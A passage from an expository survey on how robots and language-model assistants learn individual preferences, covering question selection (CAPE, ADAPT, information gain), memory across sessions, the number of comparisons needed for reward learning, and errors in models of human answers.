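| Put mugs in the left-hand bin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The robot's belief about the bin doesn't change, because both types are equally likely to want the left-hand one. To choose questions, Bose and colleagues tried asking about whatever the robot is least sure of, which here would be the bin. Another rule is to ask the question with the largest information gain about the type. The bin question has no information gain, since neither answer would help the robot predict anything else.

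In one of the paper's examples, two users want to know why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks both about conversational tone. One rates it 5, so CAPE asks about humour next, while the other rates it 1 and is asked about formal definitions. After five questions, CAPE has found each user's three preferences.

For their main results, Bose and colleagues replaced the types with a linear regression that predicts each rating from the ratings the user has already given. The regression worked better and has only about 12,000 parameters.

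### Why a single final score teaches so little

One alternative is to use reinforcement learning to train a language model to ask good questions. The model asks five questions, a second model writes a response, and a judge scores how well the response suits the user. That score is the only feedback, and it doesn't identify which of the five questions helped. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

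With 20 criteria and five questions, there are about 1.9 million possible sequences (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16). Bose and colleagues argue that the learner has to try a substantial share of them to learn which work for which users, so the practice it needs grows exponentially with the number of questions.

Complete profiles avoid the problem, because every answer is a direct observation of one preference. For the version with user types, the number of questions needed to learn the population's preferences grows roughly as

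$$\frac{K\,C^2\,V}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $K$ is the number of types, $C$ the number of criteria, $V$ the number of possible ratings and $\varepsilon$ the error that the designer will tolerate. The number of questions the assistant will later ask doesn't appear. One complete profile with 20 criteria takes as many questions as four practice conversations, but it yields 20 labelled answers where the conversations yield four scores.

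The exponential count applies most clearly to a learner that treats each sequence separately. A neural network can generalise from one sequence to similar ones, so the real gap may be smaller. The argument also assumes someone can collect complete profiles. That seems feasible for explanation styles, but harder for the distance people like to keep between coffee and a laptop, which they may never have put into numbers.

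### How much the questions add

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on four sets of problems with simulated users. They scored each method on a scale where 0% is an answer with no personalisation and 100% is an answer written with the user's true profile. The reinforcement learner was an 8-billion-parameter language model trained with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones.

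| Method | Medicine | Maths | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% | 75.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, five questions | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% | 68.5% |

The reinforcement learner's questions barely depended on users' answers. In maths, it asked every user the same questions. To match CAPE, it needed 2.5 times as many questions in maths and 7 times as many in medicine. On the other two sets, even after 15 questions it did not match the result CAPE achieved with one.

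The questions help less than these ratios suggest. An assistant that asks nothing and assumes everyone has the population's average preferences already beats the reinforcement learner on three of the four sets. CAPE's five questions add about 5 points to that assistant's score, roughly a fifth of the gap between it and a perfect profile. Choosing the questions carefully adds even less. Random questions scored within about 0.01 of the best selection rule on the judge's five-point scale, and CAPE's selection saved about one question per user. But when the researchers removed the learned correlations, extra questions barely improved on the population average.

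So most of the benefit comes from knowing about other people, and the questions help mainly because each answer carries over to other criteria. But people don't always fit the pattern. In the desk example, one hurried owner in five wants the robot to hold the mug by the handle, and a robot that relies on the correlation will get this wrong for those owners until it asks. The simulated users also answered consistently, and real people may not.

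A new product has no earlier users to learn from. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model's general knowledge instead. When a traveller is choosing between trains, for example, the model estimates how much they would pay to save an hour. A fixed formula converts such estimates into feature weights, and the traveller's actual choices then update the weights through the same exponential formula that Jeon and colleagues use.

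On seven datasets of real people's choices, this starting belief was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than an uninformed one before the person had made any choices. On a measure that also accounts for how confident the predictions are, it did as well as a belief based on a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people. On accuracy alone, it matched a survey of at most about six people on all but one dataset. Details such as age and income added little on most datasets, so the language model mostly contributed knowledge of the task. A company that has surveyed a few dozen customers would probably do as well without the language model.

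### Asking in the middle of a task

CAPE chooses from a list of criteria and asks all its questions before the work starts. A robot making breakfast may have no such list, and may not know there are two kinds of milk until it opens the fridge. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on this kind of problem in a text simulation of a home, with 16 simulated people and eight breakfast tasks, such as preparing an omelette. Each person has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or cereal in the bowl before the milk, and five or six of them matter in any one task. At every step the agent can act or ask an open question, which a language model answers in the person's place.

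Language models tend to assume what people want instead of asking. Patel and colleagues' training method, Reflection-DPO, corrects this with a *teacher*, a language model that can see the person's preferences, and a *student* that can't:

1. The student works through a task, and at each step the teacher proposes its own action.
2. Where the two differ, the student writes a question that might have led it to the teacher's action. If the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, the question could be about toppings.
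3. The method checks whether the question makes the teacher's action more probable for the student. If the increase is large enough, the question becomes the training example.
4. If the question doesn't help, the teacher's action becomes the example, unless the student finds it too improbable to learn from.
5. Training makes the student more likely to produce the example than its original action.

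The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. The questions are essential. A student trained only to imitate the teacher satisfied just 16.5% of preferences, because the teacher already had the answers and so never demonstrated asking questions.

These are the results with people the student hadn't met in training:

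| Agent | Questions per task | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 28.6% |
| Untrained, reasons step by step | 2.4 | 36.8% |
| Reflection-DPO | 9.5 | 42.9% |
| Asks before every action | 22.4 | 50.8% |
| Teacher, sees the preferences | 0 | 65.5% |

The first few questions help the most. The untrained agent asks two or three questions and scores 8 points higher than with none, while Reflection-DPO asks seven more and gains another 6 points. Its training did not penalize questions, and it asks four or five more than there are relevant preferences. Nine or ten questions about one breakfast is a lot, especially as the agent keeps no memory of the person and would ask them all again the next day.

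The teacher's score suggests that asking questions can't solve the whole problem. Even though the teacher could see every preference, it failed on about a third of them, sometimes through simple mistakes such as toasting the bread but forgetting the butter.

The order of questions matters too, since there's little point in asking about favourite directors before finding out whether someone likes action films. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) use complete profiles of film fans to teach a model to ask general questions first. A large language model sorts the entries in a profile from general to specific and writes a question for each. The method then deletes the entries one by one, starting with the most specific. Each deletion gives a smaller model a training example, in which it sees the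 remaining profile and must produce the question that would restore the deleted entry.

After training, the smaller model started from an empty profile and could ask up to ten questions to rebuild it. It tended to ask about genres and decades first, and about humour and special effects later. ROUGE, a measure of how much wording the rebuilt profile shares with the true one, rose from 0.40 before training to 0.68 after. However, the simulated user looked up the answers in the true profile. The model learned to ask about what these profiles contain, but the experiment didn't check whether the answers led to better film recommendations.

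### Memory across sessions

Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026), in *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, studied what an assistant can gain by remembering. Their benchmark has 100 simulated users, each with three preferences, such as bullet points, no pleasantries or a summary at the end. The problems come from five sets, two in maths and one each in logic, general knowledge and medicine. Each user works with the assistant for 20 sessions per set, with a new problem every session, for a total of 10,000 sessions per assistant.

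The user keeps a draft answer and improves it only when the assistant's reply is both helpful and in the preferred style. If the style is wrong, the user says so. After each session the assistant writes a *reflection*, reviewing the conversation and updating a page of notes on what the user wants and how to provide it. The notes go into its instructions for the next session, and another step picks out the relevant ones at each turn.

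Good notes were hard to write. When Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, used this memory without special training, its task success fell by 1.03 percentage points. Mehri and colleagues then trained it with GRPO. For each practice conversation, the model wrote several reflections, and a judge compared them with the messages in which the user had enforced a preference. Reflections scored well if they covered all of those preferences and invented none. After this training, the model with memory had a task success rate 3.43 percentage points higher than the original model without memory.

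For a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the averages over the five problem sets put the gains in perspective:

| Condition | Problems solved | Corrections per session |
|---|---|---|
| Users have no style preferences | 62.3% | none |
| Preferences, no memory | 41.8% | 2.98 |
| Preferences, with memory | 46.4% | 1.96 |
| Preferences stated in the instructions | 46.3% | 1.61 |

With memory, the user made about one fewer correction per session. The reductions in corrections and conversation length grew fastest over the first five sessions and then levelled off, while the gain in problems solved was more erratic. One would expect an early levelling-off when there are only three preferences to learn.

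But the preferences lowered success by about 20 points, and memory recovered fewer than 5 of those points. Writing the preferences into the instructions did no better than memory, and the user still had to correct the assistant more than once per session. So failing to learn the preferences can't explain most of the remaining loss. The model struggles to follow them while solving the problem, and the benchmark is strict, since its users refuse to learn from a correct explanation in the wrong style.

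Good notes worked better than full transcripts. The transcripts of 20 sessions averaged about 21,700 tokens (word fragments), and the notes averaged 216. On the medical problems, giving the model the full transcripts lowered its success rate from 45.8% to 44.1%, while giving it the notes raised the rate to 50.0%.

Mehri and colleagues also had 19 people solve problems in series of three sessions, using an assistant with or without memory. By the third session, the median coding conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. In series that mixed writing, maths and coding, the median was 4 turns with memory and 8 without. Participants also rated the assistant with memory much higher for remembering their preferences.

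Some participants commented, though, that the assistant felt less personal when the subject changed from session to session, and that restating a preference worked better than relying on the assistant's memory. The ratings don't clearly show the first problem, since they were no lower in the mixed series by the third session. However, the researchers had assigned only general preferences in that series, such as seeing a plan first, which should carry over more easily than a rule about naming variables. Three sessions are also too few to say much about long-term use.

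### When people don't say what they want

The simulated users in MultiSessionCollab make learning unusually easy. Their instructions describe the preferences as non-negotiable and tell them to ask explicitly for a change whenever the assistant violates one. The assistant therefore has to record what the user said but rarely has to infer a preference. A real user might skim an overlong answer and move on without complaining.

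Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, get part of their evidence from weaker signals. A small model extracts rules from the conversation, such as "when solving algebra, show each step", and stores them as cards. For each new message, the system scores the cards by

$$s(m) = s_0(m) + z \cdot v_m$$

where $s_0(m)$ is how relevant card $m$ is to the message, $v_m$ is a list of numbers that describes the card, and $z$ is a list of weights for this user. The highest-scoring cards go into the assistant's instructions. The system then looks for keywords in the user's next message. Words like "thanks" count as approval and move $z$ towards the cards it has just used, while words like "redo" move it away. One part of $z$ lasts across sessions, and another starts from zero each time.

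Hao and colleagues tested this on maths and coding problems from a version of MultiSessionCollab with 60 users, 60 sessions each and an average of 43 preferences per user instead of three:

| Memory | Problems solved | Sessions that ran out of turns | Tokens the user wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards and user weights | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |
| Reflections | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| None | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
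| Cards without user weights | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
| All cards, every time | 50.9% | 33.4% | 226.8 |

With this many preferences, neither reflections nor user weights made much difference to the number of problems solved, and the gap between the two was not significant. However, the user wrote about 17% less with the full system than with no memory. Adding every card to the instructions was worse than having no memory, so a memory also has to be selective.

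The weak signals only help choose among the cards, whose contents still come from what users say. The weights also captured little about individuals. Users with similar preferences had barely more similar weights (rank correlation 0.04).

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, removed the explicit statements. Their four simulated users never name a preference and only react to what the assistant does, for instance by correcting it or letting a shortcut pass. Each user has 14 preferences about how the assistant should work with them, such as whether it should ask before acting, with separate settings for work and personal life. The assistant has 99 sessions over four simulated months to learn them. Human annotators checked a sample of sessions and found that 99.3% of the reactions conveyed the preference.

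Li and colleagues tested four memory systems with four language models. The systems that search past conversations for relevant passages were no better at choosing the right setting than an assistant with no memory. A system that keeps notes in files did better, but it applied preferences in the wrong contexts. That is a serious fault here because about a third of the preferences differed between work and personal life. Participants in Mehri and colleagues' study had described the opposite problem, that too little seemed to carry over when the subject changed.

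Stored preferences can also go out of date. Among 1,554 sustained interests that *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analyses, 77% kept recurring, but 13% faded. A memory has to give interests that fade less weight over time.

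## How many answers it takes

COIL's robot asks once per kind of object, CAPE asks five questions per user, and Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game. Vats and colleagues argue that methods needing hundreds or thousands of preference queries can't work for a robot that learns on the job. These numbers differ partly because some answers give a learner much more information than others, and some learners have much less to find out. Information theory measures both in *bits*.

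### Answers measured in bits

One bit is the information in a reliable answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. More generally, if a robot gives probability $p_i$ to possibility $i$, its uncertainty in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and an answer is worth the amount by which it lowers this uncertainty on average. With four equally likely bins, the uncertainty is 2 bits. An error-free choice among the four lowers it to zero, so COIL's single question settles the matter.

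A comparison provides at most one bit of information, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Errors in the person's answers quickly reduce that amount. In the earlier example with two candidate rewards, the person answered correctly 70% of the time. The robot started with 1 bit of uncertainty and had 0.88 bits left after one answer, so the answer provided 0.12 bits of information.

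| Answer | Information |
|---|---|
| Choice among four bins, no errors | 2 bits |
| Choice among four bins, 10% errors spread over the other three | 1.37 bits |
| Comparison, no errors | 1 bit |
| Comparison, 90% correct | 0.53 bits |
| Comparison, 70% correct | 0.12 bits |

On this scale, about 17 comparisons at 70% reliability match one error-free choice among four bins. Picking one of the 1,371 candidate rewards in Jeon and colleagues' robot-arm study takes 10.4 bits if all are equally likely. That requires at least 11 error-free comparisons, or an average of at least 20 at 90% reliability and 88 at 70%. Real numbers should be higher, because these minimums assume every question splits the remaining possibilities evenly.

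### Why fewer answers can be enough

Jeon and colleagues' robot arm behaved correctly after only three pieces of feedback, partly because some feedback carries more information than a comparison. An error-free choice among $n$ options can carry up to $\log_2 n$ bits. Putting four clips in order has 24 possible outcomes, so it can carry up to 4.6 bits. A demonstration on a grid with a trillion possible paths could in principle carry 40 bits.

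In practice, a demonstration gives the robot much less information about the reward than that, because many rewards lead to the same path. On the original desk, the best route is either the straight one or the detour, whatever the laptop penalty. Even a perfect demonstration therefore gives the robot at most one bit of information about the penalty.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a robot that learns from three kinds of feedback. Demonstrations outline the whole task, corrections refine one part of the motion, and rankings show which complete attempts were better. The robot learns from all three by comparing what the person did with nearby alternatives. It bends a demonstrated path in various ways, then trains a neural network to score the original above every bent version. One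 demonstration can produce any number of these comparisons, but they all come from a single act by the person, so they provide less information than the same number of separate answers.

The robot also doesn't need to identify the exact reward. If the 1,371 candidates led to only eight equally likely ways of moving the arm, three bits would be enough to choose the right one. This is why Jeon and colleagues' robot could stop with several candidates left.

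*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) uses the same idea to save clinicians' time. Clinicians compare pairs of patient outcomes, up to a fixed number of comparisons. The method picks the comparisons that should reveal most about the treatment effect for a given patient, and doesn't ask about details of the clinicians' preferences that wouldn't change the estimated effect.

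Knowing what other people prefer also reduces how much the robot has to ask. If 85% of earlier households used the kitchen bin and 5% used each of the other three, the robot's uncertainty about a new owner is 0.85 bits instead of 2.

### When it pays to ask again

One question may not be enough if the person answering can make mistakes. COIL treats each answer as certain, so there is no reason to check it. The following illustration uses COIL's costs, 20 for a question and 100 for a wrong placement, but assumes that the person sometimes answers incorrectly.

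Suppose a mug can go in one of two bins, and the person names the wrong one 10% of the time. The robot asks once, then puts away $n$ mugs. Its expected cost, leaving out the work of moving the mugs, is

$$20 + 0.1 \times 100\,n = 20 + 10n$$

If it asks three times and follows the majority, it goes wrong only when at least two answers are wrong. The probability of this is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

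so the expected cost is $60 + 2.8n$. The two extra questions cost 40 and save 7.2 per mug, so they pay for themselves from the sixth mug onwards.

The robot can do better by asking twice, and a third time only if the answers differ. This always gives the same result as taking the majority of three answers. The first two answers differ 18% of the time, so the robot asks 2.18 questions on average, and the expected cost is $43.6 + 2.8n$.

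| Mugs | Ask once | Ask three times | Ask twice, and again if the answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 62.8 | 46.4 |
| 3 | 50 | 68.4 | 52.0 |
| 4 | 60 | 71.2 | 54.8 |
| 5 | 70 | 74.0 | 57.6 |
| 6 | 80 | 76.8 | 60.4 |
| 20 | 220 | 116.0 | 99.6 |

These calculations assume that nobody notices the misplaced mugs. If the person corrects the robot after the first one, a wrong answer does only 100 of damage. The expected loss from asking once is then about 30 however many mugs follow, so repeating the question would be a waste.

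The calculations also assume that errors are independent. Someone who thinks "left" means the robot's left will give the same wrong answer three times, so showing them what the robot is about to do would work better than repeating the question.

### Choosing questions by information gain

If each answer is worth only a fraction of a bit, the choice of question matters a great deal. The *information gain* of a question $q$ is the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about the reward $R$ from hearing the answer $y$. Zhou and Biyik write it as a difference between two uncertainties about the answer:

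$$\text{gain}(q) = H(y \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_R\big[H(y \mid q, R)\big]$$

The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure it would be, on average, if it knew the reward, which is the noise in the person's answers. A good question has an answer the robot can't predict now but could if it knew what the person wanted.

When the desk robot asks someone to choose between the straight route and the detour, a person with the larger laptop penalty picks the detour 73% of the time, and a person with the smaller penalty picks it 45% of the time. If the robot assigns the two penalties equal probability, the first term is 0.976 bits and the second is 0.916, so the answer gives only 0.06 bits of information about the penalty.

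Now suppose the straight route spends 5 of its 10 steps above the laptop, and the detour takes 45 steps. The detour totals −4.5 under either penalty, while the straight route totals −6 under the larger penalty and −3 under the smaller one. The person picks the detour 82% of the time if the penalty is the larger one and 18% if it is the smaller one, so the answer gives 0.31 bits of information, about five times as much as before.

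The second term keeps the robot from asking pointless questions. If the robot shows the person two identical routes, the answer would be unpredictable even if the robot knew the reward, so the gain is zero. A rule that used only the first term would rate this question highly, because the robot can't predict the answer. A choice between the straight route and a 200-step detour also has almost no gain, since everyone picks the straight route.

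When the reward model is a neural network, the robot can't list every possible reward. It can instead sample reward models that fit the answers so far and look for a question where each model confidently predicts an answer but the predictions differ. Getting a good sample quickly is difficult. Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty in a 200-dimensional summary of the network instead of in every parameter, and updates this uncertainty estimate after each answer.

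On 12 simulated control tasks, with a budget of 60 comparisons per task, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers as well as or better than four other ways of representing uncertainty. It also trained about five times as fast as the usual method, which trains several networks side by side. Information gain was the only rule for selecting questions that matched or beat random selection for all five methods. Two simpler rules, one based only on how unpredictable the answer is and the other on disagreement between the models, did worse than random selection for at least one method. Robots trained on the learned rewards performed as well as, or slightly worse than, robots trained on the true rewards.

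### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

The same formula can choose between types of feedback, since it requires only the probability of each possible response. Jeon and colleagues tested this on eight grids of 25 by 25 coloured squares, using four for learning and four for testing. The unknown reward depended on three weights, one for each of red, green and blue. In each of ten rounds, the robot could ask for a demonstration between two points or a comparison of two paths.

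The simulated person never made a mistake, so each response simply ruled out some of the candidate rewards. The robot estimated how many would survive the best question of each type, then asked the one that left fewer. (It averaged over possible demonstrations but assumed the less helpful answer to a comparison, which slightly favours demonstrations.)

In results averaged over 50 true rewards, demonstrations narrowed the candidates quickly at first but soon stopped helping. Comparisons were slower but eventually more precise. The robot that could use both lost less reward on the test grids than one limited to demonstrations, and it needed fewer rounds than one limited to comparisons. It typically began with demonstrations and switched to comparisons later, the same order that earlier researchers had chosen by hand for motion planning and Atari games. This order also fits the machine-teaching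 results, in which demonstrations did best with little feedback and comparisons did best with unlimited feedback.

The experiment counted each request as one round, however much effort it took. If a demonstration gives five bits for 100 units of effort, and a comparison gives one bit for 20, both give the same amount of information per unit of effort. Jeon and colleagues note that a robot could account for effort when choosing what to request. The best time to switch would then depend on the person and the task.

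Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) measured part of this difference in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Twelve people who answered comparison questions rated the physical demand 3.8 on a standard workload questionnaire, while another twelve who gave demonstrations by guiding a robot arm by hand rated it 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Comparisons took less physical effort, but the study provides no good evidence that they took much less mental effort.

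### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

A robot that starts with demonstrations may learn something false from them. For example, someone concentrating on the laptop may carry the coffee too close to another person, and the robot may infer that the coffee's distance from that person doesn't matter. It then has to use its first few questions to correct the mistake.

Merker and colleagues' method first sorts the features into three groups, using the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of what is relevant to the task. For features that the person taught well, the robot keeps what it learned. For relevant features that the person taught badly, it discards what it learned and starts from complete uncertainty. For irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, it assumes a weight close to zero. The robot then chooses questions by information gain, so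 it asks about the badly taught features, which are the ones it is uncertain about.

The researchers tested this in two simulated scenes. In one, which closely resembles the desk robot's task, an arm carries coffee past a laptop and a person. The robot received ten demonstrations before it asked any questions. Across 20 combinations of badly taught features, it earned 13.0% more reward after five questions than with the standard method, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the other scene.

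Twelve people then answered ten questions in each of two versions of the coffee task. Aiming the questions at the badly taught feature significantly improved the learned reward, as did telling people which feature to watch. However, the researchers told participants which preferences to express and gave the robot the correct list of badly taught features. When the robot identified those features itself in simulation, it was sometimes wrong. It then threw away good information and did worse until further answers replaced that information.

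### Hundreds of questions for one user

Ten questions can be enough to learn a lot about a person's preferences when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Park and Collins (2026) studied a harder case in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. An assistive robot such as an exoskeleton affects several outcomes for its wearer, who may value them in complicated ways. The robot has to learn both what the wearer values and what outcomes each setting produces for that wearer. Each question requires running a new setting and having the wearer compare it with the previous one, which Park and Collins assume takes two minutes.

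They simulated 30 users with eight outcomes each and counted the questions needed to predict a user's comparisons with 10% error:

| How the robot chose its questions | Questions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 32 hours |
| By information gain | 563 | 19 hours |
| By looking one step ahead | 413 | 14 hours |

For each possible answer to a question, the look-ahead method computes how its predictions would change and how much uncertainty would remain across a whole set of difficult comparisons. It therefore scores a question higher if the answer would show how the robot's settings affect this user, because the robot can then ask better questions later.

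Plain information gain became less useful as the number of outcomes grew, and with the most outcomes it needed more questions than random choice. Park and Collins suggest that it tends to select questions about regions where the robot has little data and its candidate rewards give very different predictions. Every method needed more questions when the answers were noisier, but the advantage of choosing questions well also grew.

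The number of answers needed depends heavily on how fine a distinction the robot has to predict. When the researchers left out the closest comparisons, the look-ahead method reached 10% error after about 50 questions, or less than two hours. Many users would probably be satisfied with that, because confusing two settings that feel almost the same does little harm.

After 1,000 questions, the settings chosen by the look-ahead method and by plain information gain were about equally good. The look-ahead method did better when the researchers then restricted which settings the robot could use, as a new device or safety rule might. A more accurate reward is therefore more useful if the robot's circumstances are likely to change.

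### Twenty thousand labels instead of 200,000

For language models, the counts are much larger. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to reduce the number of comparisons needed to train a model with nine billion parameters. Their baseline was *offline* training, which collects all the comparisons using responses from the original model, then fits a reward model, then trains the language model against it. Their own algorithm differs in four ways:

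1. It works *online*. After every 64 comparisons, it updates the reward model and the language model, so the next comparisons use responses from an improved model.
2. It adds a small positive number, an *affirmative nudge*, to every training signal. Without it, performance rose for a while and then collapsed.
3. It attaches 100 small networks to the reward model, each giving a slightly different estimate of the reward. How far they disagree measures the system's uncertainty, at the price of less than 5% more parameters.
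4. For each prompt, it generates 16 responses and asks about the pair on which the 100 estimates disagree most about the probable choice.

One of the prompts asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would give the system almost no information, since they mean the same thing. The algorithm instead picks "positive" and "Neutral", where the choice shows which reading the rater prefers. Like information gain, this rule excludes questions whose answers are uncertain only because of noise. If all 100 estimates give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, they agree, so the system doesn't ask the question.

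The algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the performance of offline training with 200,000, measured by how often a rater would prefer the trained model's response to the original model's. That is more than a tenfold reduction, compared with the two- to fivefold reduction that Asghari and colleagues found in earlier work. The reduction comes from all four changes together, so it can't be attributed to better questions alone.

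The larger figure in the paper, a thousandfold saving, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's results,

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ comparisons, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Extending the curves, they predict that a million comparisons with the new algorithm would match a billion with offline training. But there were only 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison each. The prediction therefore goes five times beyond the data for the new algorithm and 5,000 times beyond it for offline training. Small errors in the fitted constants could change the result enormously at that distance. The tenfold saving is a measurement, but the thousandfold one is a reason to run a larger experiment.

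Other research confirms that the choice of pairs can matter, but not every rule for choosing them helps. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses a common strategy that favours responses that might turn out to be very good, then asks the person to compare two of them. Suppose there are three responses, and the best one has not yet come up. The system may keep asking the person to compare the other two, which gives it no information about how either compares with the best one.

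Li and Yan prove that the system can keep performing badly for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the penalty for straying from its original model weakens. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that it is still performing badly after about 11,000 rounds. They propose comparing a response from the current model with one from the previous version, which avoids the exponential delay, at least in the simplified setting they analyse, where there is only one prompt.

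In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found little benefit from active selection. They trained four language models of up to seven billion parameters with an online version of DPO, and compared random pairs with pairs chosen by an active rule. The active rule gave no consistent improvement in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help one model, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed when it trained on random pairs.

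These results are compatible with Asghari and colleagues' because the selection rules are very different. Oh and colleagues' rule picks prompts where the model's output is uncertain, then the pairs of responses whose estimated rewards are furthest apart. Those estimates already predict a clear preference, so the model learns much only when the prediction is wrong. Oh and colleagues tested only this rule, and they trained without a separate reward model, an approach that Asghari and colleagues also tried and found uncompetitive. Still, random questions are a strong baseline when the model already produces varied and sensible responses.

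### What the counts mean for one person

The 20,000 answers in Asghari and colleagues' study came from a simulated rater, a large reward model trained on real human feedback, which made its choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. The algorithm was learning this one fixed rater's preferences across writing, coding, science and many other subjects. That is close to learning what makes a response good in general, and a company can divide the work among thousands of raters, so one person does not have to give all 20,000 answers.

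One person could hardly answer that many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short clips. At that rate, 20,000 comparisons would take between 17 and 28 hours, and reading two long responses takes longer than watching two clips. A million comparisons, the number in the extrapolation, would take at least 800 hours.

The saving that Asghari and colleagues measured could mean that fewer answers are needed to learn what people in general want, which CAPE learns before working with a new user. But their experiment doesn't test how quickly a system can learn where one user differs from the rest.

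Pooling answers from different people can even make preferences harder to learn. When Zhou and Biyik trained five methods on comparisons from a crowd of annotators, none predicted the answers well, and they attribute this to disagreements among the annotators. Their own method assumes a single person with one set of preferences, as do most of the calculations above.

Park and Collins' counts come closest to measuring how many comparisons it takes to learn one person's preferences from scratch. Fairly clear differences took about 50 comparisons, and fine ones took more than 400. But their users were simulated too, and a real wearer might tire or change their mind well before the fourteenth hour.

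## When the model of the person is wrong

Collecting more answers averages out a person's random slips but doesn't correct a mistake in the robot's model of the person. It can even make the robot more certain of something false.

The earlier robot, choosing between two candidate rewards, assumes that 70% of answers are right. If so, the true reward leads by about 40 answers after 100. But if the camera angle makes the laptop look farther away than it is, and 60% of the answers favour the wrong reward as a result, that reward leads by 20 on average after 100 answers. The robot then calculates odds of $(7/3)^{20}$, more than 20 million to one, in favour of that reward. Another 100 answers would make the robot even more confident in the wrong reward.

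Some modelling errors do less damage. If the robot assumes the person is right 70% of the time but the true rate is 60%, it becomes confident too soon but still settles on the true reward. *Misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* argues that, outside very narrow domains, no model of human behaviour will be free of error. If so, researchers need to know which errors a learner can tolerate.

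### Hard because close, hard because hidden

Under the Bradley-Terry model, when people split evenly between two options, the options are inferred to be about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that such a comparison can be *hard because close*, meaning that the options are similar, or *hard because hidden*, meaning that one is much better but the difference is difficult to notice. For example, two routes that differ by one step are close, but if one route drags the gripper's sleeve across the keyboard just out of the camera's view, the difference is hidden.

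Xing models the logarithm of the odds that the person picks the first option as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward the person would see if they took in everything relevant. The *attention* $\beta$ plays the same role as the rationality coefficient, but can vary between questions. The default $\eta$ represents habits such as picking the left clip.

The idea comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort. In that theory, $\beta$ is one divided by the cost of information. Xing uses the theory to motivate the formula but doesn't derive it in full generality, so the results below depend on the formula describing people reasonably well.

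### Three clips in the wrong order

Xing gives an example in which every majority is correct and the fitted reward still ranks the items wrongly. Suppose the desk robot has three clips, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Clips B and C show the laptop clearly, but clip A comes from an awkward angle, so comparisons with A get less attention. There are no defaults. With one choice of numbers that fits Xing's example, the results are:

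| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds | People who pick the better clip | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A or C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B or C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The Bradley-Terry model treats log odds as differences between rewards, so they have to add up. If A is 0.4 above B, and B is 2.0 above C, then A must be 2.4 above C. But the answers put A only 0.4 above C. Going around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A, the log odds sum to

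$$0.4 + 2.0 - 0.4 = 2.0$$

when they should sum to zero. Xing proves that a single set of rewards can reproduce the log odds exactly only if every such cycle sums to zero.

The fitting procedure still produces a compromise answer. When the log odds are small and each pair is asked about equally often, it spreads the discrepancy of 2.0 evenly over the three pairs, about 0.67 each. This would turn A's lead of 0.4 over B into a deficit of 0.27. The exact calculation gives a deficit of 0.12, with A at 0.98, B at 1.11 and C at 0. The robot therefore ranks B first, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

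Asking each question a million times would only make the percentages in the table more precise, and the fit would stay the same. But if the robot asked about A and B twice as often as about each of the other pairs, the fitted model would rank A first again, so the learned reward depends partly on which questions the robot asks. If attention were equal for all three pairs, the log odds would add up, and attention would only scale every reward by the same factor.

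### What low attention costs

Even a learner that knows how much attention each answer received has to pay for low attention. Suppose it wants to know which of two options is better, with at most a 5% chance of error, and the reward gap is $\delta$. Xing proves that any method needs at least

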